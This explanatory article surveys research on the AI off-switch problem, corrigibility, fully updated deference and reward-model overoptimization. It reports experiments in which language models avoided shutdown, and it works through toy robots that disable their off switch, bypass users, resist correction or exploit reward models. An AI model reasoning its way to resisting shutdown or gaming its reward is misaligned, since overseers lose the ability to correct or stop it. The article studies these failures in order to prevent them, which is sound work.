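If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting beats the best alternative by

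σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot expects to gain because the person doesn't overrule it at random. The second is what it would expect to lose if they did. If the person's choice doesn't depend on U, the slope is zero and only the loss remains.

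Making the robot more uncertain makes it more willing to wait, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy report of a customer's preferences, and varied how uncertain the robot remained after reading it. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the quality of the report. Extra uncertainty made it less useful because a robot that ignores good evidence about what people want will often propose the wrong thing. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

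Neth considers a simpler kind of mistake. Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, whatever the hotel is worth to her. In the confident case, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. In Russell's original case the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, so Rob should ask unless the answer is misleading more than about 31% of the time. A robot that is confident enough will act without asking, however small the error rate.

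Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie, deceive herself or have a strategic reason to hide what she wants. A designer could try to make Rob assume that none of this happens. Neth replies that such a system would be bad at tasks that require a realistic understanding of people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

How much this matters depends on the stakes. At an error rate of 2%, asking about the hotel is worth 39.7 and booking is worth 40, so a penalty of half a point for bypassing Alice would make Rob ask. If all these values were a thousand times larger, the penalty would have to be several hundred points. Neth worries most about irreversible actions, where a single failure to defer could be catastrophic, and sees no good reason to assume that such failures would be extremely rare.

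### Listening without obeying

Rob, Neth's confident agent, satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem, so it should want free information. But when Rob defers, it receives information and also gives up the option to ignore it.

Suppose the error rate is 2% and Alice says no. Either she likes the hotel and answered wrongly (0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018), or she dislikes it and answered correctly (0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098). Rob's probability that she likes the hotel falls from 90% to 0.018/0.116, or about 16%. But the hotel is worth 45 on average if she likes it and only −5 if she doesn't, so booking still has an expected value of 0.16 × 45 − 0.84 × 5, or about 3. Rob therefore books the hotel, even though he believes Alice probably meant no.

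Hearing the answer and then choosing freely is therefore worth 40, the same as not asking, while letting Alice decide is worth 39.7. Good's theorem guarantees that an agent loses nothing by listening to people, but the agent may still not do as they say.

An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may even avoid evidence because it could be misleading, and an agent with imprecise probabilities can have a similar reason, as with the housemate's note about the magazines. Neth adds that Good's theorem assumes the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sufficiently advanced agent would realise that its own reasoning could malfunction. Any doubt about whether it will update correctly can make it rational for the agent to refuse free information in some situation, although this doesn't establish how often such situations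 would arise.

Neth concludes that strong assumptions about how an agent reasons make it possible to prove that AI systems will defer, but many real agents may not satisfy them. Weakening the assumptions covers more agents but allows much less to be proved.

### Learning from a person's choices

In the original game, the robot starts with beliefs about U but cannot learn more about U before it moves. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a game in which chance decides the action's value. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that this version treats an irrational person as someone who always picks the worse option, and that its robot does not learn the person's preferences.

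In their version, the person first sends the robot a list of choices. For example, someone who likes risotto might compare recipes containing different amounts of butter. The robot infers how much the person would like each recipe, then considers replacing their usual one with a new one. It can make the change, leave the recipe alone, or let the person decide. Benavoli and colleagues prove the following:

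| Person's choices | Robot's estimate of their utility | Letting the person decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Certain | Never worse than the alternatives |
| Rational | Uncertain | Always best |
| Sometimes mistaken | Certain | Never best |
| Sometimes mistaken | Uncertain | Best in some cases |

They also simulated robots that learned from 30 noisy choices, using 1,000 randomly generated utility functions. A robot that kept only its best estimate never let the person decide. Robots that kept a distribution over possible utilities, even an approximate one, sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid models that provide no measure of their own uncertainty. Their result applies to robots that calculate the best action from an estimate of the person's utility, so it does not rule out training a neural network to defer directly.

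If communicating with a person carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of its reward will never let the person decide, even if the person is rational. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise people who value the off switch not to penalise a robot for consulting them.

The way developers collect preferences can also weaken the case for deferring. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that developers usually ask people to choose the better of two answers from a language model, even when people can't compare the two. Someone who can't compare them may choose one today and the other tomorrow. The robot will take this for irrationality, which gives it less reason to defer. Letting people say that two options are incomparable would avoid this.

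### When the machine knows something the person does not

The original theorem assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that the best plan can require the robot to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In their main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The user's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

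| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from its waiting. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and a user with version 2.0 should approve. The average result over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user's best decisions stay the same, but a user with version 1.0 no longer blocks legacy code that would have worked. The average is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest that any pair of policies can achieve. A user who knows the assistant's policy can also infer that the code is modern when the assistant waits.

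Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, always waiting is among the assistant's best policies. The assistant never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. However, it does not necessarily wait more often as the person learns more.

Suppose the user's version is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B:

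| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait. The user approves only version 2.0, and the average score is 1. If the user can see the whole number, the assistant does best to run type A without asking and wait with type B, which the user blocks only on version 1.0. The average score rises to 4/3, but the assistant waits half as often. Waiting every time would have scored only 7/6.

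Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less often and lower the average result. In another example, an assistant can offer to fix a programmer's bugs, which helps novices more than experts. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it should ask unless there are many. If it can't distinguish some from many, it should ask only when there are few, and the average result falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

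If the assistant can tell the person everything it sees, always waiting is again among the best policies. But being able to report only part of what it sees can make the assistant wait less than if it could report nothing. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant should always wait if it can send no messages, and should almost never wait if it can choose between two messages. With a third message it can report everything, and should again always wait.

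These examples are deliberately simple, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often similar cases occur in practice. The assistant bypasses the person in these games because doing so gives the person a better result on average. Garber and colleagues are still concerned, because the payoffs in a model may not capture everything that people care about. If the −1 in the first example left out some further harm, the user could not prevent it.

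### Obedience to imperfect people

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can follow it or do something else. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers what the person wants from all the orders so far, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

They prove that the second robot never does worse on average than the first, as long as its model of the person is correct. It obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best. Its eventual advantage over a blindly obedient robot is largest when the person makes many mistakes, but it also learns more slowly from such a person because their orders are weaker evidence.

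The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a delivery robot's model includes speed and cost but not noise. If its owner orders it to take a slow, expensive route past fewer houses, no combination of speed and cost could explain the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake. In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

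Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to detect the problem. A robot that adopts whichever reward function best fits the orders, without using a prior, should follow a person's first order if any reward function it can represent would justify that order. So the robot can obey its first ten orders and check, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had come first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and did not worsen the others' performance. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but to "err on the side of obedience" for now.

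Their results support the common reply to Neth that a robot with good reason to think a person is mistaken should not always defer. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is driving too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual control. An uncertain robot that can tell these cases apart is working as intended.

Neth accepts that the robot is rational by its own standards, and that its behaviour may look sensible to others if its prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people even if nobody could write down the right reward function. If the robot defers only when its prior leads it to, designers need to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth adapts an example from Russell, in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky permanently orange. A machine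 confident enough that people would approve, and slightly doubtful of their answers, would go ahead without asking.

Another approach is to make the agent's willingness to stop depend less on what it believes about the action. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this to a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent could generally prefer to continue its task but prefer to stop when someone asks it to.

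Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave language models maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or by telling them that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad takes this as a sign that clear, well-explained requests matter. The models may have been following a clearer instruction, so their compliance is not evidence that they were uncertain about their goal.

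In their second article, Benavoli and colleagues make such a preference absolute. They give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, which means that the robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers its task only to break ties. If C is 1 for complying and 0 for evading, and V is the value of the task, then

(C, V) = (1, 0) is better than (0, 1,000,000)

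No amount of confidence in the task could then justify evading a shutdown. The rule would also have to forbid the agent to keep people from giving the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such a preference would be hard for a robot to learn from examples of people's choices, so designers would probably have to build it in. They would also have to decide who may give the instruction, because a car that obeyed every passenger would stop when the toddler told it to.

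## What happens once the agent has learned all it can?

The robot in the off-switch game could act, switch itself off or let a person decide. A robot in the real world could often also stop people from switching it off, keep learning what they want, and then act without asking. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers only because people know more about its goal would do better to learn what they know, and after that it has no reason to defer. Clark points out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves warned that a robot with another source of the same information might disable its switch, learn, and only then decide.

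Researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to prevent an employer from firing them.

### A garden and three goals

Suppose a robot is laying out a garden. Its owner wants vegetables, flowers or a lawn, and the robot thinks the three are equally likely. The garden is worth 1 if the robot plants what the owner wants and 0 otherwise. If the owner switches the robot off and takes over, the garden will be the right kind but less well made, so it will be worth 0.7. The robot could also watch the owner and ask questions until it knew what the owner wanted, then plant it, but the delay would reduce the garden's value by 0.05.

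| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Plant its best guess now | 0.33 |
| Let the owner switch it off and take over | 0.70 |
| Keep running, learn, then plant | 0.95 |

If the robot couldn't learn first, it would defer to the owner, and more uncertainty would give it more reason to. With a thousand possible gardens, its best guess would be worth only 0.001, so even a poor gardener would do better. But adding possible gardens does not reduce the value of learning first, as long as the robot can still find the answer. It prefers to let the owner take over only if learning would lose more than 0.3 in value.

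The prospect of learning can give the robot a reason to disable its switch while it still has no idea which garden the owner wants. Suppose it could disable the switch on the first morning, and it thinks there is an even chance that the owner would otherwise use the switch before it finished learning. It expects 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.825 if it leaves the switch working, and 0.95 if it disables it.

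The owner might do better than 0.7 by switching the robot off and repairing it or buying a better one, and could end up with a garden worth 0.97. Deferring would then be better than learning. But to defer for this reason, the robot would have to believe that its replacement would serve the owner better than it could itself after seeing all the evidence.

The way an agent learns could also do harm. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, warns that a sufficiently advanced agent might take its programmers apart to learn everything about them, then act on what it found. An agent that already knew people wanted to stay alive would reject this method, so the warning applies to agents that lack very basic knowledge about people.

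### Uncertainty that no evidence can remove

Designers might hope to preserve deference by making the robot unsure of something it can never find out. This doesn't work, because an agent that can learn nothing more acts on its average reward as if that were its known goal. According to *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a post on the LessWrong forum, what makes such an agent cautious is the information it expects to gain. The post measures this as:

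expected gain = E[ KL(beliefs m steps from now ‖ beliefs now) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A robot that expects to discover which of the three gardens its owner wants has an expected gain of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, while an equally uncertain robot that expects to discover nothing has an expected gain of 0. According to the post, an agent's expected gain falls towards zero fairly quickly as it acts and learns.

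Unanswerable questions also weaken the case for deferring. Letting the owner take over was worth 0.7 because the owner would plant the right thing. But a robot that believed this could wait for the owner to plant the first row, see what the crop was, and take over. If the owner's behaviour were unrelated to the true goal, the owner would plant the right thing only a third of the time. Handing over would then be worth 0.7/3, or about 0.23, less than acting on the robot's own guess.

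Learning what the owner knows may still take time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an assistant can remain unsure after watching a perfectly rational person act, when every action that is best under the true goal is also best under another. Suppose digging a bed is the only sensible first step for vegetables, while digging a bed and clearing a path are equally good for flowers. If the robot thinks these two goals are equally likely and sees the owner dig a bed, its probability for vegetables rises to 1/(1 + ½), or two thirds. It would rise no further however rational the owner was. If later actions are more revealing, this uncertainty only postpones the problem.

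Once the evidence runs out, the agent's behaviour depends on its prior. This includes its assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to their goals, which no evidence can confirm. If the owner reaches for the switch while the robot is only watching, the robot takes this for a mistake, because under all three candidates it would produce a better garden than the owner. Suppose there is also a fourth candidate, Harm, under which the robot is doing damage it hasn't noticed. If Harm is true, carrying on is worth −1, while letting the owner take over is still worth 0.7. The owner reaches for the switch 98% of the time if Harm is true, and 2% of the time otherwise.

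| Prior probability of Harm | Probability after the owner reaches for the switch | Value of carrying on | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 0.30 | Allow it |
| One in a million | 0.005% | 0.95 | Resist |
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | Resist |

Each attempt to use the switch multiplies the odds of Harm by 49 if the robot treats the owner's mistakes as independent, so the robot that began at one in a million would give way at the fourth attempt. If it attributed the mistakes to a single lasting confusion, four attempts would be little stronger evidence of Harm than one. A robot that assigned Harm zero probability would never give way.

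### Carey's faulty robots

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies what such errors do in some very small games. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the robot's reward function values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The robot has the right prior over θ but doesn't account for the possibility that its code is wrong.

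The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends and however much it learns about θ. In 5% of games the code is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These games lower the average by 2.5, and no other game gives the human more than 2, so the average is below zero.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown before the damage happens. The faulty robot ignores the order because it still expects to gain by continuing. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to shutdown orders, the human can tell every robot to take the safe action, then shut down any that doesn't. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9.

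Hard-coding also fails if the robot can find a route on which no shutdown order can reach it. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes the working robots shut down too, so the human gets nothing. If the reward equals what the robot expected to gain by continuing, the result depends on small differences. The faulty robot accepts shutdown if the detour is slightly worse for it than the direct route, but takes the detour if it can gain slightly by doing so, for example by using the switch's parts for something else.

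Carey says that, with trivial changes, a wrong prior would cause the same failures as the wrong sign. The proofs that uncertain robots defer assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct, but a robot with either fault may never come to hold correct beliefs.

Even a check for faulty models can miss one. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should obey at first while testing its model against the person's orders. Carey imagines a robot whose code treats two different actions as one. The person always chooses the better action, but the robot sees only the shared label and concludes that it predicts the person perfectly. When it starts deciding for itself, it always takes the worse one. If the better action was shutting down, the robot would ignore every later order to do so.

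Carey chose the numbers to produce these failures, so we can't use the games to estimate how often a real system would fail. They show that a robot can be uncertain about its reward, update its beliefs correctly and still resist correction because of an error elsewhere. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. The robot would also need some incentive to keep the module. Carey thought such systems were quite feasible but did not produce one.

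### Is this an objection to reward uncertainty?

In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Alexander (2022) explained Yudkowsky's argument using an agent that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. The agent asks for their favourite colour, then ignores their objections. Alexander published replies from Russell and Yudkowsky.

Russell answered that no agent could be so certain of such a bad goal unless its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He added that "do nothing, keep observing" is an action. In the off-switch game, an uncertain agent would let people veto that action too, unless it already knew what they would decide. He saw no problem if observing were guaranteed to be harmless. In the garden example, Russell is right about the robot that gives Harm a probability of 1%, but not about the robot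 that gives it a probability of zero.

Russell added that the prior need not be perfect. An agent pursuing a slightly wrong reward might still give people 99.9% of the value they would get from the true one, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. But the missing 0.1% is a measure of lost value, and a reward function that looks almost right can still lead to very bad results, as it did for the household robot that neglected the garden.

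Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, not when it becomes certain. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to state would leave the agent's average reward far from human values at that point. Russell had compared a rule for learning values to an algorithm for square roots, which is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but argued that if the rule contained a mistake, the agent would not let anyone correct it.

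A defender of reward uncertainty can extend Russell's point by arguing that if the prior includes the true reward and the agent reasons well, it resists shutdown only when people would be worse off without it. If the agent is mistaken, its prior or its reasoning is at fault, and such errors would threaten almost any design. On this view, fully updated deference combines the familiar difficulties of finding a prior that includes the true reward and keeping the agent's beliefs accurate even though training may favour effective action over accurate belief.

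This reply rebuts the claim that uncertainty must lead to disaster, but it concedes a good deal. Many researchers want corrigible agents because they doubt that anyone can specify a learning process that arrives at the right objective, and they want to be able to fix the process when it fails. Reward uncertainty cannot provide that safeguard, because it depends on the same learning process it is supposed to make safe. It could still be useful while an agent has a lot left to learn, or if researchers came to understand human values quickly enough to keep improving the prior.

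Others see no need for an agent to defer once it has learned what people want. Rohin Shah, in a comment on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, said he did not find fully updated deference very compelling. He thought that if the other problems with learning a distribution over rewards somehow vanished, maximising expected utility under that distribution would be fine, even though the system would prevent people from shutting it down and so be "aligned but not corrigible".

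An agent that has learned the right goal and one that is confidently wrong would both resist being switched off, so people would need some other way to tell them apart. They could do the learning first in a system that cannot act, then inspect the result before giving it to a capable agent.

Russell and Yudkowsky agree on more than is apparent from their exchange. Russell accepts that an agent with a fixed, known goal won't want people to switch it off, and Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect learning rule would produce an agent that serves people well. Alexander identifies the crux as whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. Yudkowsky's argument holds if it could, and Russell's if not. The two disagree about whether anyone can find a good enough prior, and about how much protection people will need until someone does.

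### Deference from another source

Arbital calls for an agent that suspects its whole formula for learning from people might be wrong, and that doesn't treat this suspicion as one more probability to average over. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) argues that designers must be sure this doubt won't fade as the agent learns. If an agent consults its overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more, the overseer eventually becomes irrelevant. Gillen notes that a toy prior that never updates on certain beliefs is easy to construct, but thinks building this into a realistic general reasoner would be an impressive achievement.

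Several recent designs therefore make deference part of the agent's goals or preferences. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores that reward, in order of priority, waiting for a person's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights that prevent the lower-priority scores from outweighing deference.

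For example, suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting earns +1 for deference and acting without permission earns −1, so waiting gains 20 points over acting. Acting could gain at most 12 points from truthfulness, 5 from caution and 2 from the task, or 19 in all. The agent therefore waits, however sure it is about the task and however irrational the person is.

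This design gives up the freedom to act without asking when that would help, as it did for the assistant whose code deletes files. That assistant could always wait without loss only if it told the user which kind of code it had. Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do harm on average. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that stopping at once does no harm on average and that the overseer always stops an action that looks worse than stopping, so the guarantee would not hold with an inattentive overseer.

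Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist a shutdown:

| | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Chance of stopping late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
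| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares early shutdowns only with other early shutdowns, and late ones only with other late ones. In each comparison, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip, so the agent allows it even though its goal is bad. To make the agent indifferent to how long it runs, trainers reduce its reward if it repeatedly chooses futures of the same length. Thornley and colleagues found that this worked well in simple reinforcement-learning agents.

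The proof applies only when the agent must give something up to resist shutdown. It also covers only shutdown, so such an agent might still resist attempts to change its goals. And the agent would not give up anything just to avoid an accident, if that accident counts as a shutdown.

Thornley turned to incomplete preferences because of theorems showing that agents with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about when they shut down. Thorstad objects that such results describe an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop, and assume that the agent doesn't mind trying to manipulate the shutdown button in itself. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about what people want is unlikely to be indifferent to disobeying a request they have just made. This argument depends on the agent caring about human preferences, whereas Thornley wants a safeguard that works even if it doesn't.

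*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses changes to goals as well as shutdown. It describes a way to convert a goal into one that gives the agent no reason to resist updates and lets people interrupt the agent partway through an action. Under a stated condition, the agent prefers the same ordinary actions under the new goal as under the old one, so it loses no performance as long as nobody requests an update. It may even perform better, because it no longer spends resources on preventing updates. But an agent that accepts updates has no protection against bad ones, so people have to control who can make them.

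Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, proposing to train AI to make deference to human control its only objective, with no moral values and no goal of avoiding harm. No other goal could then override deference, but the agent would have no moral objection to a harmful order. Gillen adds that Harms's agent lacks the built-in sense that it may be flawed. When it helps people build its successor, it refrains from "fixing" the design only because they don't want it to, which gives it a strong incentive to let them make certain mistakes. Harms relies on the agent's strict preference against manipulating people to counter that incentive.

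## Does allowing for a reward model's uncertainty stop its exploitation?

Most of the uncertain agents described so far exist only in proofs and small simulations. Language models offer a more practical test. Developers often tune them to maximise the score given by a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements, though they know this score is an imperfect guide to what people want. Several research groups have tried to make the training allow for the reward model's errors.

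### From comparisons to a score

To build a reward model, developers show people a prompt with two answers and ask which is better. They then give a language model an extra output that produces a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x, and adjust the model until the scores predict people's choices. The predictions follow the standard model of noisy comparisons, so the predicted chance that people prefer an answer rises with how far its score exceeds the other's.

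Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model itself, now called the policy, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term penalizes moving away from the starting model, as measured by the KL divergence. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

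### Why a single score carries no doubt

A reward model may base a score of 4 on thousands of comparisons between similar answers or extrapolate it from quite different ones, and the score alone doesn't show which. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, so that only the randomness of training differed. The ten models gave widely varying scores to one short answer about who created Superman, a disagreement that couldn't be detected from any single score.

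That variation reflects a shortage of data, so more comparisons would reduce it, but they would not reduce disagreement among people. If half of all raters prefer a blunt answer and half prefer a gentle one, a reward model trained on enough comparisons will correctly give the two answers equal scores. But a reward model that had never seen such answers might also score them equally, so we cannot tell from the scores whether raters disagree or the model lacks data.

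The labels can hide disagreement too. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual training data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) give a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. They suggest recording how confident the rater was.

### Quality rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimises a reward model increasingly hard. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and optimised a language model against each proxy. They then used the gold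 model to check the results.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. The gold score, measured from its starting level, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict the results for samples of up to 60,000.

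Larger reward models and more data led to better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance from the starting model. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance.

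Simple random errors would not explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy will then, on average, have a true score 2 points above average, so a higher proxy score still predicts a better answer. For quality to fall, extreme errors must be more common than in a normal distribution, or the errors must depend on the kind of answer that optimisation favours.

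*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers found a similar rise and fall in 2024 with methods that train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Groups of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them should score lower on the others. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine the scores of such a group, or ensemble: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. According to Hahami and colleagues, the last two, which are more pessimistic, reduced reward hacking.

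In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues examined how much the members of an ensemble differ. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed. For each of three tasks, they then made five reward models from each language model, again varying the seed, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation, and writing summaries faithful to a source.

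The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. For the Reddit summaries, the medium-sized ones averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two reward models built on different language models each chose the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time on the summarising and conversation tasks. Training a policy against one reward model increased the disagreement among the models about that policy's answers.

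Ensembles of five did better than single reward models. The best ensembles had members built on separately trained language models, which are expensive to produce. Members that shared a language model tended to make the same mistakes. Using the members' lowest score worked less well than using their average, their median, or their average minus the standard deviation.

Eisenstein and colleagues also faced the reference-point problem of worst-case planning. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so each reward model can add its own constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt. The researchers added a training term that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

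Some faults persisted in every ensemble. Policies tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants tuned for helpfulness overused stock formats. In one case, every ensemble member gave a positive score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

### A pessimistic effective reward

Coste's three rules might seem unrelated, but Hahami and colleagues derive all of them from one formula. They replace an answer's single score with a probability distribution p over its possible rewards. For an ensemble, p can simply give each member's score the same probability. They then imagine an adversary who may swap p for a gloomier distribution Q but must pay for the difference. The answer's effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

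r̃ = min over Q of [ E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) ]

The solution takes three steps:

1. Let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)], and let Q* be the distribution that gives each reward r the probability p(r) exp(−r/β) / C. This moves probability from high rewards to low ones.
2. Substituting Q* into the adversary's total gives, for any Q, E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) = β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C.
3. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The adversary therefore does best by choosing Q*, which leaves only the last term.

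The effective reward is therefore

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, so r̃ is close to the average score. When β is close to zero, it can make almost any change, so r̃ is close to the lowest score. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). This is Coste and colleagues' variance penalty, but they left its size open, and the formula sets it at 1/(2β).

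Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 2, 2 and 8, and give another answer 4, 4 and 4. Both average 4. At β = 1, the first answer's effective reward is

−log[ (e^(−2) + e^(−2) + e^(−8)) / 3 ] ≈ 2.4

The second answer's reward stays at 4 for any β. Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the policy's KL penalty, though they note that the two need not match. The best policy then multiplies the first answer's starting probability by e^2.4, rather than the e^4 it would use if training used the averages. This makes the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's about a fifth of what it would be with the averages.

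| β | Effective reward of 2, 2 and 8 | Average minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 3.63 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.04 | −36 |

The variance penalty is a good approximation when β is large. When β is small, it can give an answer a lower reward than any member gave it, because it also penalises the high score of 8. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles whose scores are roughly normal, because a handful of members is too few to show much about the distribution's finer shape. Even the variance, when estimated from five members, has a typical error of about 71%.

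Uncertainty alone doesn't make the formula pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the signs reversed, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian model with no adversary. This version gives the disputed answer a value of 6.9, so training would favor answers on which the reward models disagree. As with inverse reward design, the designer has to add the caution separately.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

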